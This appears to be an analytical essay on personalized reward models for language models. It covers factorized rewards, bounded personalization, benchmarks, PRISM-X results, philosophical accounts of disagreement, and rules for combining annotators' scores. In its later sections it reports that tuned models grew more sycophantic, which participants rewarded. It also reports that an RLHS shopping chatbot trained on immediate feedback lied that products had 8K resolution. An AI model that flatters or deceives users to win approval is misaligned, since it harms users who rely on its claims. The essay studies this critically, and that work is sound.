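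Weighted sums have a similar ambiguity, as *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* points out. One can replace the base functions with mixtures of them and adjust everyone's weights to compensate, and every product w_u · φ stays the same. The penalty on large weights fixes their scale but allows any rotation, because rotating a list of weights doesn't change its size. For example, if one base function measured accuracy and another brevity, an equally good pair would measure "accurate and brief" and "accurate rather than brief". So accuracy may not get a base function of its own that a developer could find and protect, even if annotators' choices contain a lot of information about it.

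In PReF's simulated data, the researchers took the directions along which scores varied most and asked GPT-4 to label them. The labels, such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", closely resembled the traits the researchers had built in. This is a sensible way to choose among rotations, but it finds what people differ on most, so it would not find accuracy if people agreed on it, as they ideally would.

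### Bounds that someone has to set

If choices cannot determine what everyone should share, someone can decide it. Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale proposed this in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) and developed it in a 2024 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They think people can legitimately disagree about how a chatbot should talk and what values should guide it, so one model trained on everyone's feedback is unlikely to represent them all. But they think some behaviour is unsafe or unacceptable whoever asks for it.

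Their framework has three tiers. National or supranational authorities set the outermost limits, organisations that provide the models can add their own restrictions, and users personalize what remains. A limit is justified by the authority of the body that sets it and the harm it is meant to prevent, not by how many annotators preferred something. This avoids the ambiguity of q, because nobody tries to infer the limits from the votes, but it creates a political problem in place of the statistical one. Kirk and colleagues object that technology companies already prescribe definitions of subjective values, and the second tier leaves companies with some of that power, though they must now state openly how they use it.

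A bound also differs from a shared part, because a large enough personal part always outweighs the shared part in a sum. Suppose a developer somehow obtained a correct q, with a gap of 3 in favour of Ramaphosa. A reward model that fits the six annotators' choices would give each of them a d_u of +5.20 towards Zuma, and their scores would still favour Zuma by 2.20. A bound has to apply outside the sum, for example by removing unacceptable responses before the personal score ranks the others. Putting correctness ahead of preference in the reward also works this way.

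The tiers don't determine where a question like the South African one belongs. Laws rarely forbid a chatbot from naming the wrong president, so the provider would have to rule out false answers. If the provider left the matter to users, the six would hear about Zuma, and the response would break no bound. The provider must also be able to tell when a response breaks the rule. A list of heads of state is enough for this question, but for harmful advice the provider needs something closer to the detailed guidelines that Röttger and colleagues gave their annotators, and people can contest those.

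### Good answers that suit different people

A test of whether a reward model has learned the personal part needs pairs of answers that are equal in the shared part. *Personalized RewardBench* is designed to provide such pairs. Its 2,830 questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. They come from a dataset in which each question has a rubric listing the points the asker needs the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one following the rubric and one avoiding it, and the benchmark counts the first as preferred.

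Five annotators then rated every answer from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, helpfulness and how well it met the person's rubric, and the researchers regenerated the answers that had problems. The table shows two of the ratings, with the answer that follows the rubric first. It also shows how often the best reward model picked that answer without any information about the person, and how often Gemini 3 Flash picked it when given the rubric.

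| Topic | Helpfulness | Meets the rubric | Best model, no profile | Gemini 3 Flash, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 4.89 and 4.39 | 4.84 and 1.46 | 72.4% | 97.8% |
| Lifestyle | 4.95 and 4.55 | 4.88 and 1.44 | 75.9% | 99.1% |
| Society | 4.97 and 4.30 | 4.93 and 1.49 | 75.5% | 98.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash was also the best model without the profile. Most of the conventional reward models were right 60% to 75% of the time, and larger ones did not consistently do better.

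A model that knows nothing about the person should score only 50% if the two answers are equally good in general. The researchers attribute the accuracy above 50% to rubrics that overlap with what anyone would want. In one example, a person with a problem at work needed advice on communicating with a supervisor, and the answer that avoided this point gave narrowly technical advice instead. The ratings also suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the answers that avoided the rubric were good but not as good, scoring 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness. Style accounts for some of the extra accuracy too, since simple classifiers that used only features such as sentence length and common function words reached 61% to 65%.

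The gap between 76% and 98% probably indicates that the rubrics contain information that general reward models lack. The size of the gap is less certain, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the answers from the same rubrics it later used to judge them, which may have made the task easier for it than for another judge.

The researchers also trained five kinds of reward model, including VPL, on people's choices from Chatbot Arena, and tested each with and without a description of the person. The description improved 12 of 15 results on an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 5 of 15 on a 3-billion-parameter model. The best result at either size, 71.2%, came from an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 3 billion parameters and no description. The test was especially hard for VPL because the benchmark has one question per person and no record of past choices, so VPL had to work from a written profile instead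 of inferring a type.

None of the people who asked these questions chose between the two answers. The label "preferred" comes from the rubric, which is based on needs the person described. These needs can be as factual as a president's name. If someone with a nut allergy asks for a cake recipe, one with almonds is a worse answer for her, whichever recipe she clicks on, though it might be excellent for someone else. In the sum, her allergy belongs in her d_u, while the six annotators' mistake about Zuma counts towards everybody's q.

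## Do people differ stably enough to be modelled one by one?

A reward model learns the personal part of a score, d_u, from a person's past choices, and a developer uses it to serve that person on new questions. This works only if people differ from one another, keep roughly the same preferences over time, and reveal them in a few dozen choices. The descriptive reading depends on all three conditions. Someone who holds the quality reading expects much of the disagreement between annotators to be error, haste or a side effect of how researchers collected the data, and so expects a model fitted to individuals to gain little on new questions.

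The disagreement rate alone can't show whether people differ stably, because people with identical preferences also disagree. If two annotators each pick A over B 70% of the time because the responses are close, they will make different choices in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of comparisons.

### Disagreement in three datasets

Dong and colleagues suggest measuring how much room a dataset leaves for personalization before trying any method on it. They count the response pairs on which any users disagree and those on which at least 30% of users go against the majority. They also check how often each user agrees with the majority vote. They apply these measures to their five labellers of Reddit summaries and to two synthetic datasets. In P-SOUPS, the simulated users hold opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and a language model wrote the responses to match those preferences.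 In Personal-LLM, each of the eight users is an existing reward model.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs with at least 30% against the majority | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (synthetic) | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM (synthetic) | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries (people) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The "room for personalization" is the gap between the accuracy of a pooled model and the consistency of the individual users. In the running example, a pooled model does best by always predicting the short vaccine explanation, which is right 58% of the time. A model conditioned on the annotator is right 90% of the time, so the room is 32 points. If the ten annotators kept their two tastes but followed them only 70% of the time, the pooled model would be right 54% of the time and the conditioned model 70%,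 and the room would shrink to 16 points.

The gains from personalization followed this pattern. They were largest on P-SOUPS, where accuracy varied by up to 36% between methods, and close to zero on the Reddit summaries. The personalized reward model of Li and colleagues performed best overall, beating separate models for each person by up to 6%. In Personal-LLM, the pooled model predicted one simulated user's preferences poorly because that user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate model recovered this user's preferences, but Li and colleagues' model did so only partly. An average over users can therefore hide the users for whom personalization matters most.

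Some methods also learned from little data. Group preference optimization trains a small network to predict choices from a handful of examples. On Personal-LLM, with 30 to 300 choices from a new user, it performed nearly as well as a separate model did with 100,000.

But the two datasets with large gains are synthetic, and their simulated users' preferences never change. The only human dataset showed almost no gain, and Dong and colleagues could not measure how consistent its labellers were, because nobody had asked them the same question twice. They guess that people's consistency doesn't exceed 0.9, by analogy with the Cronbach's alpha that researchers look for in questionnaires. That coefficient measures how closely a questionnaire's items correlate, not how often a person repeats a choice, so 0.9 is only a rough guide.

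The Reddit figures could even come from five people with the same preferences. Suppose 43% of the pairs are toss-ups on which each labeller picks at random, and on the other 57% each labeller goes against the shared preference once in 30 comparisons. The five would then disagree on 49% of pairs and split three to two on 27%, and each labeller would agree with the majority about 85% of the time, as in the table. The real labellers' preferences probably did differ a little, perhaps over length, but measures of disagreement can't establish that.

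### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* provides a more direct test. In September 2025, its researchers brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated responses for PRISM about two years earlier, and had them compare four models:

- the base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta
- the same model after tuning on the pooled choices of all PRISM participants
- the same model after tuning with Li and colleagues' method, which puts ten learned vectors for each participant in front of the prompt
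- personalized prompting, in which an untuned Llama model received a written description of the participant, either their demographics alone or with a summary that GPT-4o had written from their earlier statements and conversations

Each participant held four conversations, three on the same kinds of topic as in PRISM and one about their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM did not cover. They wrote one opening prompt, saw responses from four models without knowing which model had written which, and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each.

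| Model | First choice | Rating, compared with base | Weekly payment, compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned on pooled data | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | – | – |
| Personalized prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Tuning on PRISM clearly helped, and the advantage held for the conversations about wellbeing too. But about three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from tuning on everyone's pooled choices. The individually tuned model scored a statistically significant 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled one. When participants' first choice was one of the two tuned models, they picked the individual one 53% of the time, a difference on the edge of significance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After the full conversations, the two tuned models didn't differ significantly in how often participants ranked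 them first.

Even a small gain is some evidence that preferences are stable, since the model had learned each person's preferences from choices made two years earlier. It isn't conclusive, because no participant talked to a model tuned to somebody else. The two tuned models also differed in their training objective and in the ten extra vectors, so part of the 1.46 points could come from the method rather than from personalization. Giving some participants another person's vectors would have separated the effect of personalization from that of the method.

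The researchers expected that pooling people with contradictory preferences would produce a model that suited nobody very well, but it didn't. One of their explanations is that most people's preferences overlap a good deal. Another is that a pooled model can adapt to people through their prompts. If people who ask about religion tend to want one style of answer and people who ask for travel tips another, the model can learn this without knowing who is asking. The participants may also have returned to much the same topics as in 2023. If the second explanation is right, people do differ, but much of the difference shows in what they ask, so the identifier adds little.

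The poor result for prompting is weaker evidence against written profiles than it looks. The researchers used small open models and didn't optimize the prompts, and most of the penalty disappeared once they accounted for the models' shorter responses.

### Stated preferences and repeated answers

The participants' descriptions of what they wanted from a chatbot barely changed. *PRISM-X* showed them the few sentences they had written in 2023, and 92% agreed or strongly agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited the text, mostly slightly. Meanwhile, the share using language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, so greater experience does not seem to have changed their minds much.

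This is good evidence that people's stated preferences are stable, but weaker evidence that they differ from person to person. It is easy to agree with one's own words, and almost anyone who wants accurate, clear answers would still want them two years later. The only theme that became significantly more common was a desire for personalized guidance, which rose from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. Participants also cared how a system learns about them, giving methods that use explicit ratings or stated preferences an average acceptability of 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

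The experiment also shows how consistently people report a preference within a few minutes. The researchers turned each participant's ratings of the four models into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave directly in the same trial. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.57. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings put about 79% of pairs of models in the same order. The favourite was the same in 68.8% of trials.

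These figures compare two ways of asking about the same conversations, so they don't measure whether a preference lasts. But they do suggest a limit on how well any model could predict someone's ranking, though a person who swaps two nearly equal models hasn't really changed their mind. Other measures diverged more. In 72.3% of cases, participants would pay most for the model they rated highest, but their stated preferences matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Anyone who reads a reward score as a description of preference has to choose which of these kinds of preference it should describe.

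The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It came close to the participants' overall ranking of the four models but predicted individuals poorly. When shown a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o ranked the pooled model slightly above the individually tuned one, reversing the participants' order, and identified that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, where chance is 25%. When it held its own conversations, it matched the participants' ranking of all four models but identified the person's favourite only 32.3% of the time. It also chose the model listed first in its input as best in 44.9% of trials and the one listed last in only 7.2%. Much of the evidence for user-conditioned models relies on simulated users, including the PRISM results of Li and colleagues and most of those for PReF. Those results may show which method is better on average,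 but they are poor evidence that a method has learned what a particular person wants.

### What the participants rewarded

The tuned models wrote longer first responses, averaging 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for personalized prompting. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a response by 1.57. After the researchers controlled for length, the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the base model, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. They take this as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen responses. This is the best support in the experiment for a personal part of the score, but both comparisons are with the base model, so they don't directly test the difference between the two tuned models.

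The researchers also had GPT-5.4 grade the responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. They compared the two tuned models with the two untuned ones, and separately estimated how much each extra point on a trait added to a participant's rating, holding length and the other traits fixed.

| Trait | Change with tuning | Effect of one point on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Specific rather than generic content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
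| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Taking clear positions | −0.11 | none detected |

Relationship-seeking covers acting as a social companion, claiming shared experiences and encouraging an emotional bond. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of how much each trait added to the tuned models' ratings: 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. By this estimate, the extra sycophancy raised participants' ratings by nearly as much as using individual tuning instead of pooled tuning did.

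Sycophancy could also build up during a conversation. When a model was more sycophantic in one turn, the participant tended to be slightly more sycophantic in the next, and the participant's effect on the model was stronger. The researchers warn that the experiment measured short-term approval, and that these traits could harm people over months of use.

The pooled model did nearly as well as the individual one because people share many preferences. We would expect this if they were all judging the same quality, but one preference they share is for being agreed with, which is awkward for the quality reading.

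### What PRISM's choices contain

The small gain from individual tuning could also be a result of the data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what pooled reward models learn from PRISM and from Community Alignment, a newer dataset. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model on different subsets of each dataset, split by participant, so that 20 copies trained on each pair and five did not. The difference in how well these two groups predicted the choice shows how much the model had to memorize it. They then looked for features of the responses and the participants that explained the models' performance.

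In PRISM, apart from the gap between a participant's ratings of the two responses, the reward models' performance depended most on which of the 21 language models had written each response. The reward models had learned which language models people tend to like, and they did worse when someone preferred a response from an unpopular one, especially if that choice was not in the training data. Participants' survey answers helped only modestly to explain the reward models' performance.

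These reward models never received the participant's identity, so the study doesn't directly test whether conditioning helps. But if older or more religious participants had preferences far from the average, a pooled model would be wrong about them more often, and their age or religion would help predict its mistakes. The modest effect agrees with Raj's finding that demographics explained almost none of the variation in how people rate. People may still differ in ways that no survey question captures.

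Some real disagreement does appear in the results. Verhoeven and colleagues found that pairs moderately hard for the models, whether or not they were in the training data, included responses that took a side on controversial political topics, where people could reasonably choose differently. The researchers call these results tentative.

Information about participants mattered more in Community Alignment, but mostly because the reward models did badly on unseen choices by participants with no more than secondary education. This may reflect how these participants were recruited rather than a difference in preferences between social groups. Almost all of them joined in a second recruitment wave, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, and suspect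 that the models had memorized something about the recruitment. A model given each participant's ID could learn the same thing, and it would look like personal taste.

### Responses that give people something to disagree about

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), who built the Community Alignment dataset, argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that older datasets understate how much people differ, because the responses people chose between were too alike. They first surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for wedding toasts or advice on public speaking.

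For most prompts, the responses differed along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare values around the world. One contrasts secular and rational values with traditional and religious ones, and the other contrasts self-expression with economic and physical security, or "survival" values. Two responses represented opposite ends of a dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

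People differed widely within every country, but the two dimensions didn't account for significant variation between countries. Knowing that someone is Brazilian or Italian therefore wouldn't help much in predicting which of these responses they prefer. This favours conditioning on the individual over nationality, at least for everyday prompts.

Chance must account for some of the spread within countries. A person's score on a dimension is the average of their choices, counting 0 for one end, 0.5 for balanced and 1 for the other end. If the 20 prompts were divided evenly, each dimension would have about seven, and about a quarter of people who picked at random would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. People in the same country chose differently in the survey, but a single round of 20 prompts can't show how many would choose the same way next month.

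Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 language models, whose English responses nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expression values. The range of these responses covered only 41% of the participants' scores. When the researchers sampled four responses in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response with traditional values, and the same was true of survival values. An annotator who wants a religious answer to a question about grief can't express that preference if all four answers are secular.

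They then tested whether this matters for training. They had GPT-4o relabel the choices in PRISM as if it always preferred one of the four values, and tuned language models on the result. With PRISM's original responses, the tuned models were hardly more likely to express that value than the untuned model, winning about half of their comparisons. When a single model had written the four responses together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the tuned models won around 70% to 90%.

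So even if an annotator applied one value at every opportunity, PRISM would contain little evidence of it. This is the best reason to think that *PRISM-X* understates what individual tuning could do, since its models learned from PRISM's responses. PRISM also has a median of only 19 comparisons per person, against 67 in Community Alignment, whose responses were written to differ in values. Comparing individual and pooled tuning on Community Alignment would therefore be a fairer test of the descriptive position. The material is unusual, though, because people deliberately given a religious and a secular answer will disagree more than people who read what chatbots normally write. Which level of disagreement is relevant depends on which of these situations a developer wants to serve.

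People's preferences vary, sometimes a lot when the responses give people reason to disagree. So far, the experiments haven't shown that real people benefit much more from a model tuned to each of them than from one tuned to a diverse group.

### Tests on contested pairs

PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark on which *SynthesizeMe!* compared VPL with pooled models, removes pairs on which personalization is unlikely to matter. It starts from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, keeps people with at least five comparisons, and uses GPT-4o-mini to remove questions whose answers reasonable people would not disagree about, such as a request to sort a list of numbers. Five language models then judge each remaining pair, with the responses in both orders, and the benchmark drops the pairs on which all five agree. The table shows how many pairs remain after each step.

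| Step | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least five comparisons | 10,092 | 52,580 |
| Questions open to personalization | 3,927 | 26,663 |
| Pairs on which the judges disagree | 1,338 | 16,705 |

The last step makes sense because some pairs set a good response against nonsense, and a person's choice there reveals nothing about their taste. Some people also pick the nonsense by accident or as a joke. But the accuracies reported on this benchmark apply only to contested pairs, which are 13% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 32% of the PRISM pairs from people with enough comparisons. A model that gets 60% of them right might do much better in ordinary use, where many choices are easy.

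The judges are also language models, so the benchmark doesn't establish that people disagree about the pairs it keeps. Five language models can disagree about a pair because it touches on values, or because the two responses are about equally good. In the second case, the same person might choose differently on another day, and no personal model could predict the choice reliably.

The pooled reward models beat other personalized methods besides VPL on these pairs, where personalization might be expected to do best. On PRISM, group preference optimization and a method that describes each person as a mix of two prototypes predicted 54% to 57% of choices correctly, compared with 62% to 64% for the pooled models. Adding written personas to the pooled models' input changed their accuracy by about a percentage point in either direction. Allowing for the pooled models' larger, unfiltered training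 data, these results still suggest that people share preferences that help predict their choices even where language models disagree.

People's choices contained some information about their individual preferences. On Chatbot Arena, a language model guided by the method's prompts gained about 0.8 percentage points in accuracy for each additional comparison from the person, up to 15. A second test compared the personas inferred from PRISM participants' choices with what the same people had said they wanted from a chatbot. With the largest model, GPT-4o-mini judged the persona a strong match for the right person 56.1% of the time and for a randomly selected person about 46% of the time, so most of the fit was not specific to the individual.

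## What is lost without a common score

Tuning a model to each person has added little for real people so far. It also makes it less clear what two people disagree about when they choose differently.

### Disagreement without error

In the running example, six annotators call the short explanation of vaccines better and four call the long one better. These judgments contradict each other if "better" refers to quality, but not if it only means "preferred by me", just as two people can give different dates for their own birthdays without disagreeing.

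Philosophers disagree about whether matters of taste work like this. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, asks whether two people can disagree about whether Picasso was a better artist than Matisse without either being at fault. *Alternatives to Relativism* gives a short proof that they can't, versions of which also appear in Kölbel's work and in a 2005 paper by Lasersohn. The proof assumes that if something is the case, anyone who judges that it isn't is at fault. Suppose Ann judges that Picasso was better and Ben judges that he wasn't. Then Ben is at fault if Picasso was better, and Ann is at fault if he wasn't.

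1. If Picasso was better, Ben is at fault, which contradicts the assumption. So Picasso wasn't better.
2. If Picasso wasn't better, Ann is at fault, which also contradicts the assumption.
3. So it is false that neither of them is at fault.

Contextualists avoid this conclusion by saying that Ann means Picasso is better by her standards, while Ben means Picasso isn't better by his own standards. On this view both are right, but they don't disagree.

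Relativists hold that Ann and Ben judge the same claim, which is true or false only relative to someone's standards. In MacFarlane's version, these are the standards of whoever assesses the claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, he applies this to knowledge, so whether "Galileo knows the earth revolves around the sun" is true depends on the standards for knowledge in the context where someone assesses it. If we apply the same account to taste, Ben's view is false when Ann assesses it and hers is false when he does, so they do contradict each other.

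But if Ann has to call Ben's view false, it is hard to see how she can also think it as good as her own. MacFarlane (2021), in *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, agrees that the central problem for relativists is reconciling genuine disagreement with equally valid standpoints, and defends his account against the charge that it preserves disagreement at the expense of equal validity. *Relativism, Faultlessness and Parity* questions whether he can fully explain how the two sides are on a par. Wright (2021) finds relativism unsatisfactory and turns to alethic pluralism, the view that truth can consist in different things in different areas. That may suit preference data, which mix questions of taste with factual questions, such as those about presidents.

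A user-conditioned reward model fits either account. The score r(x,y,u) can stand for how good the response is for u, or for how good it is by u's standards, and the numbers are the same. What a disagreement is evidence of matters more for training. *Disagreement, relativism and doxastic revision* (2014) points out that learning of a faultless disagreement never rationally requires anyone to change their mind, and for this reason doubts that relativists have preserved disagreement at all. The same problem arises with votes. The four votes for Ramaphosa count against Zuma in a pooled model, but in a user-conditioned model they give no reason to think the six are mistaken and can at most help predict what the six will choose.

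Under the descriptive position, a model can still be wrong about what a person prefers. If it predicts the short explanation for someone who wants the long one, a developer can find the error by asking that person. And even if which answer is better depends on the person, whether Zuma is the president does not. Someone who holds the descriptive position can therefore say that the six have a false belief. But she can't learn this from the score, which records only that they prefer the answer.

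### Whose preference is stronger

Suppose a developer needs one response for two users. User 1 picks A over B 90% of the time, a reward gap of 2.20 in favour of A. User 2 picks B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41 in favour of B. Adding the gaps seems natural, and the sum favours A.

The Bradley–Terry model, however, assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If each person has their own noise level s, the chance of choosing A over B becomes σ(gap/s), where the gap is that person's score for A minus their score for B. Multiplying both User 2's scores and their noise level by six leaves every predicted probability the same, but it changes which answer has the higher total score across users.

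| | User 1, A minus B | User 2, A minus B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal noise | +2.20 | −0.41 | +1.8 |
| User 2's scores and noise six times larger | +2.20 | −2.43 | −0.2 |

In the first row, User 2 hardly cares which response they get. In the second, they care more than User 1 but choose carelessly. For example, someone with a nut allergy might skim the ingredients and pick the recipe without almonds only 60% of the time. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell these two cases apart.

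Poddar and colleagues ran into this problem with variational preference learning, because different values of z produced scores on very different scales. This made it harder to train one policy for all users and to find where users' preferences diverge. They therefore replaced each raw score with the average chance that the user would choose the response over others sampled from the data:

scaled score of A for type z = the average of P(A over B | z) across sampled responses B

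Each user's result for a response always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose A and B are the only responses and each is compared with the other. User 1 gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, while User 2 gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. A wins with a total of 1.3 to B's 0.7. Multiplying User 2's scores and noise by six doesn't change these totals, because the formula uses only the chances of choosing each response.

This gives a definite answer by assuming that the more consistently people choose a response, the more they care about it, so the allergic user's 60% counts as a weak preference. For one person, the formula matches the Borda count described earlier. Averaging it over everyone gives the Borda count for the whole group, provided that everyone's scores use the same set of comparisons. A developer who conditions on the person, scales the scores this way and adds them up therefore gets the pooled ranking again, and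 B still beats A in the earlier example with three groups.

Poddar and colleagues train a policy to serve each type of user separately instead of adding up users' scores. The stipulation does little harm here, since scaling never changes the order of one user's responses. They also tried dividing each type's scores by their average, but this badly distorted the rewards and made the method fail in the maze. This is expected because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero and so no meaningful average. Dividing by the maximum score worked reasonably well, though they call it unprincipled.

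### Combining scores, and lying about them

The usual theoretical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues summarise it in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), if each person and the AI system satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't set the weights, and multiplying someone's scores by six has the same effect on the sum as multiplying their weight by six. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that comparisons between people need a moral justification that utility theory can't provide, though they don't claim that such comparisons are impossible. The theorem also assumes that everyone holds the same beliefs, but the ten annotators hold different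 beliefs when they answer the South African question.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, estimate a reward function for each person and then combine them. Their family of rules for N people is

combined score = (1/α) log( (1/N) Σ exp(α r_i) )

where r_i is person i's score for a response. As α approaches 0, this becomes the average. As α falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the lowest score that anyone gives the response, so the rule favours whoever is worst off. Suppose there is also a medium-length explanation of vaccines, which all ten annotators find acceptable:

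| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Each of the four | 0 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Combined, α = 0 (average) | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Combined, α = −1 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Combined, α → −∞ (lowest) | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

The average picks the short explanation, and the other two rules pick the medium one. Choosing α is a moral decision about how far to favour the people a response serves worst, and it cannot be derived from preference data.

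The lowest-score rule also needs the zero points of different people's scales to match. Adding 1 to each of the six annotators' scores changes none of their predicted choices, but it makes the long explanation win with a lowest score of 1.0, although the six like it least. This shift doesn't change which answer wins on average, but a change of scale can. If the four annotators' scores and noise double, the long explanation wins on average too.

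To prove that combining scores gives the same result as combining stated probabilities, Park and colleagues assume that everyone's scores have the same lower bound. They also mention Nash bargaining, which subtracts each person's lowest score from all their scores and then multiplies the results across people. Changing a person's zero point or scale doesn't change the winner under this rule. In the example it picks the medium explanation, because the short and long ones each leave somebody with zero. But the result depends on which responses are in the set. If there were also a garbled explanation that everyone scored −3, Nash bargaining would pick the short one.

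Once people's scores affect each other, some have a reason to lie. Park and colleagues study annotators who state the probability that each answer is better, instead of picking a winner. In their example, one annotator puts 60% on the first answer and 40% on the second, and all the others put 20% and 80%. The rule for combining these takes the lowest probability anyone gave each answer, here 20% and 40%, and rescales them to sum to 100%, which gives one third and two thirds. If the lone annotator instead claims 87% and 13%, the lowest values become 20% and 13%, and the result is about the 60% and 40% he wanted, however many others there are. Averaging would limit the effect of the lie. With nine others, the honest average for the first answer is 24%, and the most extreme lie raises it only to 28%.

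Their remedy is to charge each annotator for the harm they do to the others. They add up the distances between the combined opinion and the other annotators' opinions, then subtract the smallest total possible without this annotator. In the example, the others all agree, so that smallest total is zero and the liar pays for the whole distance he moved the result. With this charge, honesty is every annotator's best strategy, whatever the others report. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most RLHF projects impose no such costs, and suggest that a government agency could tax annotators or a company could adjust their pay. Their proof assumes that each annotator's dissatisfaction and charge simply add up. This makes one unit of distance worth the same amount of money to everyone, but money may be worth more to some annotators than to others, so the problem of comparing people remains.

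The descriptive position can be defended well against most of this, because when each person gets their own response, there is no need to add up scores and no reason to lie. The problem remains when one response has to serve several people, such as a default for new users or a message in a group chat. The quality reading can avoid adding up scores in these cases, because it needs only the gap in quality between A and B, but it then has to treat either User 1 or User 2 as the worse judge.

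The same difficulty can arise within one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but also that they aren't equally good. The Bradley–Terry model can only give the two options equal scores, which implies that a slightly better job offer in one country would settle the matter, although she might still be undecided.

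### Choosing a response and being better off with it

Even if a developer knew exactly what someone would choose, giving it to them might not do them any good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the preferences a method elicits, such as an annotator's clicks, from preferences about one's own welfare and from judgments that also consider morality and law. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted short stories. Counting their answers may measure how much they would enjoy it, but not whether they think a chatbot should do this.

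Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that annotators in RLHF seldom report their preferences as users. Annotators instead judge whether a response meets criteria such as helpfulness or truthfulness, as OpenAI's labellers did with the Reddit summaries. On this account, a model learns a standard from the annotators' choices, which is close to the quality reading. For general-purpose assistants, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the standard of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant would learn what each user prefers, but would also give weight to the values behind those preferences and refuse to harm other people. Such an assistant could still use a user-conditioned score to learn what the user wants, but its goal would not be to maximise that score.

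Someone who holds the descriptive reading can respond by changing which preference the score describes. It could describe what a person would choose after seeing how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that advise people on purchases, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot knows the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer has to rely on the chatbot to learn about the features. The customer then buys one product or none. The true utility is

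- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet their requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest product that meets it, divided by the price they paid.

Someone who needs a television with 8K resolution and pays $1,000 when an $800 one would do gets a utility of 0.8. For each task, Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, played the customers and made the comparisons. In ordinary RLHF, the simulated customers judged the conversation right after making their decision. As training went on, their satisfaction rose steadily while their true utility fell until it was negative, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did.

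In the alternative, hindsight simulation, the customer sees a simulated outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution they need, before giving feedback. Satisfaction and utility rose together, and utility ended up positive. With this training, the chatbot in the same case told the customer that none of the products had 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues report that hindsight training also improved both measures in an online study with real people.

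Liang and colleagues explain that immediate feedback depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise these expectations by lying. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the outcome look better. They argue that this holds even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because its errors don't depend on the chatbot's answers.

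The simulated customers in the experiment have no other way to learn about the features, so the gap between what they choose and what benefits them is probably close to its widest. Someone comparing a short and a long explanation of vaccines, by contrast, can see which one is easier to read. The customers also have clear, fixed requirements, which makes it easy to calculate what is good for them.

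Hindsight also changes what the score depends on. The customer decides whether she needs 8K resolution, but whether a television has it is the same for everyone. The simulation therefore supplies a common part of the score that the choices alone couldn't separate from personal taste. The simulation could presumably lead most of the six annotators to choose Ramaphosa, but only if the developer had put the right name into it.

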